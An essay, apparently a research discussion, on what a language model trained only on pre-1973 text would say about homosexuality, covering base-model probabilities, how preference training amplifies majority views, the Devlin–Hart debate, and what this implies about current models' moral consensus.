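Even with a well-worded prompt, a clear verdict from a base model is only a likely continuation of the text. Old books contain many statements of views their authors rejected. A reformer might write that homosexuality is a vice, according to the clergy, then spend ten pages arguing against them. A novelist might give the same words to an unpleasant character. The model learns from all of these sentences, and a one-word completion cuts off whatever would have followed.

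For this reason, researchers should be careful with claims such as Broadstreet's that these models encode the "normative patterns of past societies". Yakura and colleagues more cautiously describe a period model as an extension of what people wrote and libraries preserved, not as a representation of what people in 1930 believed. The gap between surviving writing and actual belief is likely to be unusually wide on homosexuality, because many people who disagreed with the printed judgment had good reason not to publish.

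Researchers could learn more from a base model by naming a speaker in the prompt. They could begin the same sentence with "The physician wrote that", "The bishop wrote that" and "His friend wrote that", and compare the verdicts. If all three were equally harsh, the condemnation would be general in the model's text. If the friend's verdicts were milder, a single overall figure would hide that division. Long continuations would also show whether the text goes on to defend or attack the first verdict.

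Researchers can also write endings in advance and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them, without drawing random samples. Yakura and colleagues did something similar to judge how well their participants had imitated talkie. They averaged the negative log-likelihood, which Luo and colleagues had used to look for leaks, over the tokens in each ending. A lower score means that the ending is more likely under the base model. They then swapped endings between the twelve sentences, so that each ending followed the wrong opening. The average score rose from 4.605 to 5.373, so a typical token was about twice as probable after the right opening as after the wrong one. The base model's probabilities therefore depend on the subject of the sentence, though the difference is modest given that the swapped endings were about something else entirely.

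Raw probabilities favour common words, so each word's probability should be compared with its probability after a neutral opening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "natural" a probability of 2% after "These things are" and 1% after "Sexual relations between two men are", while "criminal" rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. "Natural" is still the more probable word, but mentioning two men has halved its probability and multiplied that of "criminal" by five. "Criminal" might reflect the law rather than a moral judgment, so the list of endings should also include words such as "wicked", "sinful" and "harmless", along with "a disease" for the medical framing.

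The materials for such a test already exist. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing talkie with its web-trained counterpart instead of with GPT-5.5. Researchers could score the same endings under both base models, without using a modern judge or forcing either model to take a side. Differences in the scores would mostly reflect differences in the models' training texts. The results would describe text up to 1930, though, not up to 1973.

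## What a model trained only on text before 1973 would endorse

No model that writes text appears to have a training cutoff near 1973, so any answer is a prediction. Such a model would most likely condemn same-sex relations in most replies, and call homosexuality an illness when the prompt used clinical language. It would also sometimes defend same-sex relations, because its training text would include Kinsey, Hooker and the Wolfenden Report.

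Confidence in the prediction should depend on what "endorse" means. If it means a base model's most probable continuation, condemnation is likely, though it would vary with the prompt. If it means the answer of an assistant whose developers post-trained it on the judgments of the time, condemnation is close to certain. If it means the conclusion a model would reach when asked to reason from the evidence and principles in its text, the outcome is much harder to predict.

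### The most probable continuation

A base model continues a prompt with the kind of text that usually follows such words. As a simplification, suppose that its training text consists of a few kinds of source, and that each prompt makes some of them more relevant than others. The probability that the model condemns is then

$$P(\text{condemn} \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, r_k$$

where x is the prompt, w_k(x) is the weight of source k under that prompt, and r_k is the share of that source's judgments that condemn. The weights add up to 1. The table works through two prompts with invented figures.

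| Kind of source | Rate of condemnation | Weight under an everyday prompt | Weight under a reformer's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Psychiatric | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reformist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of condemnation | | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The everyday prompt might begin "Most people feel that relations between two men are", and the model would complete it with a condemnation with probability 0.54 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.76. The reformer's prompt might begin "Having found no evidence of harm, the committee considers that relations between two men are", and the same model's probability of condemning would be 0.18 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.38.

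On these figures, if popular and psychiatric text keep their two-to-one ratio, a prompt has to give reformist text about 45% of the weight before condemnation becomes the less likely outcome. Reformist writing made up far less of the published record than that, so the model would be likely to defend homosexuality only if the prompt already sounded like a reformer's writing.

Reporting only the majority verdict of repeated draws, which Yakura and colleagues favoured for their reference answers, can hide this division. If the true rate of condemnation were 0.76, the majority verdict of 25 draws would almost always be condemnation. If the rate were 0.38, it would still be condemnation about 11% of the time. In the other 89%, a reader who saw only the majority verdict could not tell that the model often gives condemning answers.

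The formula is only an approximation, because a model does not store its sources separately and can blend them within a sentence. It also counts "sinful" and "sick" together. A clinical prompt would make the model draw more on psychiatric text, changing the wording of the condemnation more than its frequency, so anyone using the formula on real output should calculate the moral and medical verdicts separately.

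Some evidence also indicates that large models are less divided than the formula suggests. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested gave probabilities near 0 or 1 for a given scenario, and that larger models had stronger and more fixed moral leanings. If a large period model did the same, its verdicts would be near 0 or 1 rather than 0.76, and rewording the prompt might make less difference. However, most current models have had post-training, which could itself produce such firm verdicts.

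### An assistant trained on the judgments of 1972

Suppose a developer in 1972 could turn the base model into an assistant by having raters pick the better of two answers. On a question about same-sex relations, one answer condemns them and the other defends them. In the 1973 survey, 70 percent of Americans called such relations "always wrong," so suppose each rater prefers the condemning answer with probability 0.7.

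Developers often collect several ratings and keep the majority's choice. With five independent raters, the probability that at least three prefer condemnation is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5 \approx 0.84$$

If the public split 70–30 on a question and a majority vote of randomly chosen raters set each training label, the labels would split about 84–16 with five raters and 92–8 with eleven, even though no rater had become more certain.

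The calculation depends on the raters being independent. If all five belonged to one congregation and always voted the same way, the majority would condemn 70% of the time, the same as a single rater. Real raters would fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement.

Training on these labels would then sharpen the majority again. In the standard theory of preference training, and with only two possible answers, the result is

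$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here p is the base model's probability of condemning, q is the share of labels that favour condemnation, and p′ is the assistant's probability of condemning. The number β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to the base model's behaviour. The table applies the formula to the two invented prompts with β = 1, a setting at which training changes that behaviour only mildly.

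| Prompt | Base model | Assistant, single raters' labels | Assistant, majority-of-five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 76% | 88% | 94% |
| Reformer's | 38% | 59% | 76% |

Even the reformer's prompt now produces condemnation more than half the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting in direct preference optimisation, all four assistant figures would be above 99%. The variation between prompts, the clearest trace of dissent in the base model, would almost disappear. This assumes that raters favoured condemnation equally often for every prompt, which is probably too strong an assumption.

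Several recent studies of present-day ratings describe the same kind of loss. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of annotators who split 60–40 between direct and nuanced answers, and argues that a model trained on the average will optimise for directness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied labels for hateful and offensive posts and found that models trained on aggregated labels were overconfident on contested cases. The paper states that extending this finding to the training of assistants is a hypothesis, since its evidence covers one boundary in one dataset with one family of models. Each post also had only three annotators, so a 2–1 split might reflect a difference in values or one person misreading the post.

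Making raters choose between two answers can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), participants could accept more than one response, and commonly did across 321 comparisons. Picking a single winner discarded other responses that most participants had also accepted. In 1972, many raters might have accepted both "it is wrong" and "it is wrong, but the police should leave it alone". If the first narrowly won each time, the assistant would rarely give the second, even though most raters accepted it.

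The choice of raters also matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) simulated majority judgments of harm by repeatedly drawing five annotators from a larger group. The majority label flipped for 17 prompts when the simulation drew only on the more consistent annotators, and for 11 when it drew only on the less consistent ones. The less consistent annotators were also more permissive. A developer in 1972 who screened for consistent raters might therefore have unintentionally removed some of the more tolerant ones, although nobody can check whether the pattern held then.

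For medical questions, a developer might skip the raters and tell the assistant to follow the profession's official position. The assistant would then call homosexuality a disorder every time until the trustees' vote in December 1973, and deny that it was one every time from that day on. Its answers would not reflect the psychiatrists who disagreed before the vote or the many members who opposed the decision afterward.

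People still use the manual in this way to judge the past. *The weight of harm* criticises a journal's defence of a 1974 study that tried to change a boy's "deviant sex-role behaviors". The journal had argued that the research could count as ethical in the early 1970s, partly because the American Psychiatric Association and its manual still treated homosexuality as pathological. The reply points out that the association had already removed the diagnosis in 1973. The study was probably carried out before it was published, so the date alone does not settle whether the defence holds. But the example shows that people who defer to a manual can easily cite an outdated edition.

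An assistant trained only on pre-1973 text would probably condemn homosexuality politely. Its developers would want a helpful tone, and professionals at the time advised treating homosexual people with sympathy and sending them to a psychiatrist. The polite tone is a guess, but the condemnation is the safest prediction in this section.

### What could be argued from published principles

Someone might instead ask the model to set common opinion aside and reason from the best arguments it has. Those include an exchange about whether the law should punish immorality. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked the Wolfenden Report in a 1959 lecture, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered in a broadcast and later in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). Burra (2018), in *HUL 360*, reprints the main texts for a philosophy course, and all of them would fall before the cutoff.

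Devlin argued that a society is held together by shared ideas, including ideas about how people should behave, and that it can fall apart from within if those ideas weaken, just as it can fall to rebels. He considered a common morality as essential to society as government, so he thought society may use the law against immorality as it does against treason. He concluded that there was no private realm the law could never enter.

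Devlin found support for this in existing law. Consent is no defence to murder, even if the victim asked to die and the killer threatens nobody else. He concluded that the law was protecting a moral principle, the sanctity of life, as well as individual people.

Devlin judged society's morality by the "man in the jury box", meaning by what twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree on after discussion, rather than by a majority count. He thought the law should step in only where people felt "intolerance, indignation, and disgust", not just dislike. He saw a general abhorrence of homosexuality in England, but said people should ask calmly whether they thought it "a vice so abominable that its mere presence is an offence". If they did, he thought society could try to eradicate it.

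Hart's central distinction was between positive morality, which is the morality a group actually accepts, and critical morality, which consists of the general principles people use to judge a group's institutions, including its positive morality. Whether the law should enforce a common moral opinion is a question for critical morality, so pointing to the opinion cannot answer it. Hart gave the example of a society that condemned and punished association between white and black people. The fact that the society held this opinion did not justify the punishment.

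According to *Taking Law Seriously* (Cane 2006), Hart found two arguments in Devlin. On the moderate reading, society may enforce its morality to keep from disintegrating. Hart objected that this was a factual claim for which Devlin had no evidence, unless "society" meant its present morality, in which case any change in that morality would destroy society by definition. On the extreme reading, society may enforce its morality to preserve its way of life. Hart thought this could justify enforcing anything that enough people believed.

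Hart also argued that punishment needs a justification because it takes away liberty and causes suffering. He thought laws on sex cause a particular kind of misery because sexual desire, unlike the impulse to steal, is a constant part of ordinary life. He drew on the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others.

Devlin replied in 1965 that he had claimed only that immorality, like subversion, could threaten society, not that every departure from common morality did. Neither could therefore be beyond the law's reach in principle. In his view, the law could change if morality changed. Cane argues that Devlin did not confuse positive and critical morality, because the view that law should follow common opinion is itself a critical principle.

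Hart's distinction between positive and critical morality also separates the three senses of "endorse". A base model's continuation reflects the positive morality of published text, and an assistant trained by raters reflects that of the raters. Only a model that reasons needs critical morality, and its training text could already include an explanation of the distinction.

Even Devlin's side of the debate gives critics material. He observed that his contemporaries found cruelty to animals disgusting, though until fairly recently hardly anyone had thought much about it. A reader could take that as evidence that a society can lack moral feelings it ought to have, and perhaps also hold mistaken ones. His jury test is also more demanding than it looks. If 70% of people condemn something, twelve people drawn at random will all condemn it only about 1.4% of the time, before any discussion.

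### From the criminal law to the moral judgment

A model that reasoned well would find much in its training text to support Hart's view that private sex between consenting men should not be a crime. In 1955, the drafters of a model criminal code for the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, saw "no harm to the secular interests of the community" in such acts. The institute's council rejected their proposal, but the full membership adopted it after a heated debate. In Britain, *The Times* published a letter for reform in 1958, signed by the former prime minister Clement Attlee and the philosophers A. J. Ayer and Bertrand Russell, among others. The Spectator's *The Crime-Makers*, published in July 1963, called Devlin's standard of disgust a "dangerously subjective" basis for taking away liberty. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967.

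A model that had read both sides could still prefer Devlin's, as some specialists do. *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* reports that in a 2013 journal issue marking fifty years of Hart's book, well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the better argument. They were, however, judging an argument about law and morality in general, decades after English law had settled the question of homosexuality.

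Hart's conclusion is about punishment, so a person could accept all of it and still believe that homosexuality was wrong, as the Wolfenden committee allowed. To conclude that it was not wrong, a model would need another premise. Mill supplies one if he is interpreted as saying that only conduct harmful to others is morally wrong, though a chapter in Burra's reader describes that interpretation as controversial. From that premise and evidence that consenting adults harm nobody, the model could conclude that homosexuality was not wrong. Bentham had made nearly this argument, but his essay was published too late to be in the corpus, so the model would have to make the argument itself.

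Someone who believed that God had forbidden homosexual acts, or that they violated a natural order, would reject the premise about harm. Many of the writers whose work the model was trained on held one of those beliefs. A careful model might well treat the moral question as depending on premises it could not settle, and endorse only the claim that homosexual acts should not be a crime.

### Evidence against authority

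The medical question looks easier because it depends partly on a factual matter, whether homosexual people show signs of disorder. Relevant evidence was in print, including Kinsey's interviews and Hooker's test results. Drescher adds Ford and Beach's work on other cultures and on animals, which supported Kinsey's view that homosexuality was common. Freud had observed it in people "whose efficiency is unimpaired" and doubted that treatment could often change it.

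The training text would also contain confident rebuttals from people with better credentials. The psychoanalysts Irving Bieber and Charles Socarides built on Rado's theory and claimed that psychoanalysis could cure homosexuality. According to Drescher, their profession broadly accepted these claims, although nobody had meaningfully verified them. If psychoanalysis had turned homosexual patients into contented heterosexuals, that would have been strong evidence for the illness model, and a reader in 1970 who trusted medical authority had good reason to think it had.

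A model that weighed its sources by authority would have sided with Bieber and Socarides, because most of their critics were outsiders to psychiatry. Kinsey was a zoologist and Hooker a psychologist, and the activists who cited their work had no medical standing. Only a very few psychoanalysts, such as Judd Marmor, challenged the orthodox view that homosexuality was an illness. American psychiatry mostly ignored the sex research, so its journals would contain many assertions of that view and few serious replies to the evidence against it.

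A calculation with invented odds illustrates the disagreement. Suppose expert opinion leads a model to give odds of 9 to 1 that homosexuality is always a disorder. Suppose also that, if it is, a skilled reader of inkblots would pick out the homosexual man in 80% of matched pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. One of Hooker's experts was right in 17 of 30 pairs, a result about 50 times as probable with a 50% success rate as with an 80% one. The odds of a disorder would fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 6.

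If the model assigns only a 50% probability to inkblots being able to detect the disorder at all, the same result only halves the odds, to about 4.6 to 1. Bieber's side could defend its view this way, but only by admitting that inkblots were a poor way to diagnose homosexuality. A model could find this problem by checking its sources for consistency, but not by counting credentials.

Text from before 1973 also contained reasons to doubt medical authority in general. Critics of psychiatry pointed to drapetomania, a nineteenth-century diagnosis for enslaved people who ran away. Doctors had once mistaken defiance of a social rule for a disease, though this doesn't prove that they had made the same mistake about homosexuality.

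Spitzer's definition of a disorder, which Drescher calls novel, finally persuaded the association's committees. Its parts were available earlier, in Freud's remark about efficiency and in the Wolfenden committee's reasons for declining to call homosexuality a disease. The model would have to combine them into a criterion and apply it to a diagnosis that most of its medical sources took for granted.

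Psychiatrists had most of the evidence for years but did not take that step until after the protests that Zachar and Kendler credit with starting the debate. This suggests that evidence alone was not enough. But the protests may mainly have forced psychiatrists to look at research they had been ignoring, and a direct question might do the same for a model. Both readings fit the history. A model has no career or professional reputation to protect, though most of its training text came from people who had both.

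A capable model asked to weigh the arguments would probably favour decriminalisation more often than not. It might reject the view that homosexuality is an illness about as often as it accepted it, and would reject it more often if the prompt included Hooker's study and asked about methods. It would be least likely to conclude that homosexuality was morally unobjectionable. These predictions are judgments based on the state of the published debate, not on measurements, and they assume a model that reasons far better than the period models built so far.

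### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would compare models that differ only in their training cutoffs. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available models meet this condition, because period models also differ from modern ones in size, style and how often they answer. Researchers would have to train suitable models themselves.

Telling a modern model to answer as though it were 1972 would not be an adequate substitute for training one only on pre-1973 text. Yakura and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that bears on a question only indirectly. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked current models to estimate how adults in a given country and year would rate the justifiability of homosexuality on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). The models captured differences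 between countries better than changes over time.

The researchers would train one model on text through 1972 and another on text through 1979, before the first reports of AIDS. A third, trained on text through 1969, would help separate the effect of the protests from that of the decision. All three would need the same design, number of tokens, and mix of books, journals and newspapers. The latest ten years should make up the same fixed share of each model's training text, so that older text does not swamp the difference. The researchers should also train each model more than once to see how much the results vary by chance.

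The researchers would choose the prompts in advance, in several period wordings, and score the base models by the probabilities they assign to prepared endings. They would ask the same questions about fetishism as a comparison. If the 1979 model were milder about both subjects, the difference would reflect a general change in tone rather than the decision about homosexuality.

The main part of the experiment would vary the evidence in the prompt. Some prompts would contain only the question. Others would begin with a summary of Hooker's study in period language, a rebuttal in the manner of Bieber and Socarides, both, or an unrelated passage of the same length. The researchers would also attribute the same study to an unnamed psychologist in some trials and to a leading psychiatrist in others.

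A model might agree with any text it is given, so the experiment also needs a deliberately flawed version of Hooker's study, in which the experts knew beforehand which men were homosexual. A model that evaluates evidence should rate this version as less convincing than the real one. The table lists what the main outcomes would suggest about the model with the 1972 cutoff.

| Response to the evidence | Most likely explanation |
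|---|---|
| Little change under any condition | Its verdict follows the balance of its training text |
| Equal change for the sound and flawed studies | It repeats what it has just read |
| Change mainly when a leading psychiatrist presents the study | It defers to authority |
| More change for the sound study, whoever presents it | It weighs the evidence |

If the 1972 model still called homosexuality a disorder when shown the sound study, and the 1979 model did not call it one even without the study, the most likely cause of the difference would be the official decision and the writing that followed it. If the 1972 model dropped the diagnosis when shown the study, its training text would have contained enough material to revise the diagnosis, at least with a prompt that drew attention to that material.

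Researchers would need to sample the model's written answers repeatedly as well as measure probabilities. They would need roughly 90 answers in each condition to have a good chance of distinguishing a condemnation rate of 50% from one of 30%. Current copyright law would make collecting the training text harder than running the test.

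## What follows for models trained on today's text

Today's models learn from text that includes the American Psychiatric Association's 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, the fifty years of argument since, and many older condemnations of homosexuality. Developers then train the models on answers that people today wrote or approved. If an assistant built in 1972 would have repeated the condemnation of its time, a 2026 assistant's acceptance of homosexuality may also come from training on the attitudes of its time rather than from better moral judgment.

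### What current models say, and whose views they match

Current assistants generally say that homosexuality is not a mental disorder, as does the American Psychiatric Association. When asked whether it is wrong, they tend to say that it is not, or to describe the disagreement without taking a side, as GPT-5.5 did in nearly a third of its first answers to the twelve questions that talkie was also asked. These statements describe ordinary use, and few published studies measure models' own verdicts on homosexuality. Researchers have mostly measured how well models can estimate opinion in different countries.

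*EvalMORAAL* (2025) compares models with the World Values Survey of 2017–2022 (19 topics in 55 countries) and Pew's 2013 survey (eight topics in 39 countries), for a total of 1,357 pairs of country and topic. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) uses items from the same two sources, including both questions on homosexuality. It compares the log-probabilities a model gives to a statement calling something morally justifiable and to the opposite statement. A model could do badly on homosexuality and still have a high correlation across all topics, because people nearly everywhere condemn stealing and a model can easily get those pairs right.

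The survey averages also depend on how researchers treat people who do not answer. *EvalMORAAL* puts answers on a scale from −1 ("never justifiable") to 1 ("always justifiable") and counts refusals as 0. If 60 of 100 people say "never" and 40 refuse, the country scores −0.6, although nobody expressed any tolerance. People probably refuse most often where an honest answer about homosexuality could get them into trouble.

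*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* tests newer models on ten World Values Survey indicators, including one on how justifiable homosexuality is. It combines the answers into a position on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to "self-expression", which includes tolerance of homosexuality. The table shows results for prompts that named a country but no year, except in the last column, where the prompts named both. That column covers the ten countries whose values moved in a clear direction.

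| Model | Average distance from the latest survey | Years behind the latest survey | Shift toward self-expression | Share of real change reproduced (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | +0.043 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | +0.085 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 0.000 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | +0.118 | 68% |

For scale, the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map, so the models placed countries fairly well. When asked about "a population of adults", with no country named, they gave answers that averaged 0.49 to 0.62 from the countries' real positions, farther than the centre of the map would have been. The adults that a model describes by default are therefore not an average of the 40 countries. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that model answers often resemble opinion in the United States, other English-speaking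 countries and Protestant Europe, where acceptance of homosexuality is high by world standards.

Three of the four models also placed countries too far toward self-expression. Most countries moved in that direction over the period, so outdated information alone would have caused the opposite error. The bias probably has another source. The scores combine all ten indicators, so they do not show how inaccurate any model's estimates of opinion on homosexuality were. An estimate of opinion is also not an endorsement, since the same model can generate both a report that most Jordanians condemn homosexuality and a statement that there is nothing wrong with it.

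*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) had already found that English-language models inferred moral norms more accurately for western cultures than for others. Training the models on global surveys helped, but made their estimates of English-speaking norms less accurate.

Models of that period also wrote about gay people differently from straight people. In *Queer People are People First*, Dhingra, Jayashanker and colleagues (2023) removed names and signs of gender from about 200 short Wikipedia biographies. They then added a sentence identifying the person as a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man or a lesbian woman, and had GPT-3.5 continue the text. The continuations expressed lower regard for gay men and lesbians than for straight people. In one example, the model wrote about the person's business success when the person was straight, but mainly about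 philanthropy and inclusion when the same person was a lesbian. These continuations did not morally condemn homosexuality, which shows that a model can accept it and still stereotype gay people.

### What pretraining and post-training contribute

A base model trained on today's web can continue a sermon, a medical guideline, a coming-out story or an insult, because its training data contains all of them. Developers alter this mixture before post-training begins, sometimes with filters that discard sympathetic writing along with abuse. Dhingra and colleagues cite research that found the filters for C4, a large web dataset, were more likely to remove documents that mentioned words such as "gay" or "lesbian".

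Post-training then narrows the range of answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances during post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, largely set those stances. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed them little with commonly used datasets, because both answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. With pairs built to express clearly opposed values, this training could override the earlier stances. An assistant's position on homosexuality may therefore depend more on the people or models that wrote its example answers than on later raters.

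Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested what happens when the training answers are divided. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three base models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on eleven mixtures that ran from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. Their measure was

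$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If a model sided with Democrats on 72 questions and with Republicans on 18, its agreement with Democrats would be 72/90, or 0.8. If 70% of its training answers had been Democratic, it would have amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

On questions that training had covered in different wording, every method amplified the majority view. This experimental result supports the idea that rating hardens a majority view. These small models exaggerated less when they reasoned before answering. Their answers then stayed close to the proportions of opinion in their training data, but were still not independent of it.

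Training also shifted answers to questions it had not covered. When a trained model was used to train a smaller one, the smaller model picked up its leanings even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer could therefore change a model's stated view of same-sex relations without using any examples about them, and might not notice.

### The argument from past consensus

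The history of attitudes to homosexuality suggests an argument about present-day models:

1. A model trained on a period's text and ratings mostly reproduces that period's moral consensus.
2. The consensus on homosexuality before 1973 was mistaken.
3. Most people who held it could not tell that it was mistaken.
4. People today are not much better at recognising their own moral mistakes.

Therefore, a model's agreement with today's consensus is weak evidence that its values are right.

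Premise 4 is necessary because the failures of 1972 would not matter now if people had since learned to detect such mistakes. The best-known defence of this premise is *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015). Williams points out that the Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained. He argues that almost every society has had serious moral blind spots, and that it would be naive to assume the present generation is the first without any.

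A model's agreement with today's consensus adds little to the reasons people already have for it, though this doesn't mean the consensus is wrong. As a made-up example, suppose someone is 80% confident in a common moral view, and a model would endorse that view 95% of the time if it is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. The model's endorsement would raise the person's confidence to only 81%. If the model would endorse a wrong view just 40% of the time, its endorsement would raise confidence from 80% to 90%. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the model would disagree with a mistaken majority, and a model trained to match the majority would seldom do so.

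Premise 1 is strongest for assistants trained on majority ratings and weaker for base models, and it may be false for a model that reasons well. For attitudes toward homosexuality before 1973, it is still an untested prediction.

Premise 3 holds for most people, which is all the argument requires. Some people could tell, including Bentham and Hooker, but their views were unusual. An ordinary reader in 1957 had little basis for trusting Hooker over the many psychiatrists who disagreed with her.

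### Does today's text put models in a better position?

Today's training text, unlike text from before 1973, includes accounts of that year's reversal and the dispute that led to it. This is an objection to premise 4, that people today are not much better at recognising their mistakes. A model trained on accounts of how psychiatrists went wrong might identify the same pattern elsewhere, for instance when experts draw conclusions about a whole group from the members who seek treatment.

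That is an advantage, but text from before 1973 also recorded reversals, including the abolition of slavery, the end of witch trials and the discrediting of a diagnosis for enslaved people who ran away. Most of its readers still condemned homosexuality. People can learn from past errors that a consensus can be wrong without learning which current consensus is wrong.

Some evidence also suggests that current models describe moral change poorly. The World Values Survey shows values in six countries, including India and Japan, moving in one direction and then sharply back. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* tested whether four models could reproduce these turns when the prompt named the year. They produced a sharp turn at the right time in seven of 24 attempts, and one of roughly the right size in only four. These reversals are much less famous than the psychiatrists' decision, so the result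 may understate how well models describe changing attitudes toward homosexuality. Still, a model can be trained on text about change without learning when or how far opinion moved.

Another objection to premise 1 is that there is no single consensus to reproduce. In Pew's 2013 survey, large majorities in Ghana and Jordan called homosexuality morally unacceptable, while few people in Spain or Germany did. A model trained on text from all these countries could not agree with all of them.

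A model's default answers nevertheless resemble some groups' opinions more than others', and post-training strengthens that resemblance. The argument works if "consensus" means the majority view among the people whose text and ratings shaped the model. There was no worldwide consensus before 1973 either. France had stopped punishing sodomy in 1791, while England still had laws against sex between men in the 1960s. The objection changes how people should describe the evidence, because a model's answers may match our views only because its developers hired people like us.

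Disagreement between countries also supports premise 3. If homosexuality is either morally acceptable or not, then either the majority in Spain or the majority in Ghana is wrong, and most people in that majority cannot tell that they are wrong.

### Facts and values

The 1973 change was partly a response to evidence on a factual question. A critic might say that the episode is therefore a lesson about bad science and has little bearing on questions of value alone, such as how much people owe to future generations. The objection is to the step from premises 2 and 3, which concern one past mistake, to premise 4, which concerns moral mistakes in general.

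The distinction is sound, but it may mean the problem is worse. A model that has absorbed a factual error can sometimes find it by checking studies against each other. A disagreement about basic values may have no equivalent of Hooker's experiment, so a mistaken majority could last longer. Williams argues that people who do terrible things because of a false factual belief commit the same wrong as people who do them because of a false moral belief. Correcting a mistake often requires both factual and moral knowledge. In his example, a society learns that killing self-aware animals is wrong, that dolphins are self-aware, and that certain fishing nets kill them.

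By contrast, the large fall in Americans' moral condemnation of homosexuality came after 1991, without any new finding of similar importance about whether it is an illness. The critic can accept the medical change as a correction and still ask why the later moral change should count as one too.

### Was the change a correction?

Many Catholics, evangelical Protestants, Orthodox Jews and Muslims reject premise 2 as a claim about morality. They can agree that homosexuality is not an illness and still believe that same-sex acts are wrong, because their reasons concern God's commands or the purpose of sex, which Hooker's inkblot tests did not address. They believe society was wrong to abandon the earlier moral consensus.

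People who hold this view can still accept the conclusion. Most Americans who answered the General Social Survey's question called same-sex relations "always wrong" in 1987, and most said "not wrong at all" in 2022. If the question has a correct answer, the majority was wrong in at least one of those years, and a model trained to agree with it would have been wrong too.

The argument therefore does not need premise 2, only the weaker claim that at least one of two contradictory majorities was mistaken. Someone who holds a traditional sexual ethic may especially welcome the conclusion, since it gives them a reason to distrust an assistant that approves of same-sex relations. But they might reject premise 4 because they believe scripture or tradition lets people recognise moral error in a way that majority opinion does not.

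A moral relativist has a more basic objection. If right and wrong are only what a society accepts, neither majority was mistaken, and agreement with the present consensus would be excellent evidence that a model's values were right for the present. Williams does not try to refute this position and says he is writing mainly for people who believe in objective moral facts.

A relativist can still be troubled by some of the history, because people can fail by their own standards. Spitzer argued against the diagnosis by pointing to such a failure, and psychiatrists could accept his argument without believing in objective morality. A relativist could therefore want models to detect inconsistencies in the consensus while denying that any consensus is objectively mistaken.

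### What one reversal cannot predict

Even if every premise is true, the argument does not show which present view will be rejected or that opinion will become more permissive. Williams emphasises that a society can err in opposite directions. It may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, and it may fight too many foreign wars or fail to rescue people from tyrants. Legal abortion is a catastrophe if a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, but if it has no such right, a culture that pressures women into continuing unwanted pregnancies does serious harm.

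Homosexuality is also an example selected because opinion about it reversed. Most people still condemn murder, theft and betrayal, as their ancestors did, so counting only famous reversals would make moral consensus look less reliable than it is. Williams avoids part of this problem because he claims that nearly every society made at least one terrible mistake, and a society can do that while being right about most things.

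He adds a calculation about the present. Suppose someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 moral questions, that current practice is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, the chance that current practice is free of catastrophe on all 15 is

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

The 46% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. If at most one of the 15 catastrophes could be real, the chance of avoiding them all would be 25%. If a single underlying error would produce all 15, the chance would be 95%. Williams considers 46% optimistic because he thinks the true list is longer, some of the risks exceed 5%, and many of the possible mistakes exclude each other. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a model that always sided with the majority might well be right on any particular question and still be wrong about something important.

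### How a model could slow moral change

A model's moral mistakes matter more if people take its advice. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that machines built to reflect common values could "calcify" those values. They note that people already leave some hard choices to authorities, and that even some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical questions. Someone who asks a machine instead has one less chance to hear from people who want to change the prevailing view. If an assistant had been answering Americans' questions about homosexuality in 1972, fewer of them might have come across Kinsey or the activists.

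Kenward and Sinclair compare the danger to a "frozen accident" in English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants survived into modern employment because later rules depended on them. The comparison is suggestive but is not evidence about machines, and they acknowledge that they had little direct data because few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite a later experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model changed their views. That makes some influence likely, but a shift after one writing task does not show that moral progress would halt.

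An alternative is to give machines more progressive values than their users have. Kenward and Sinclair warn that a small group of engineers would then have to decide which values counted as progress, and that this group would have less claim to legitimacy than one that followed public opinion. Users might also resent being corrected, since people tend to belittle those who seem to claim moral superiority. An assistant that defended homosexuality in 1972 might have pushed some users toward the opposite view.

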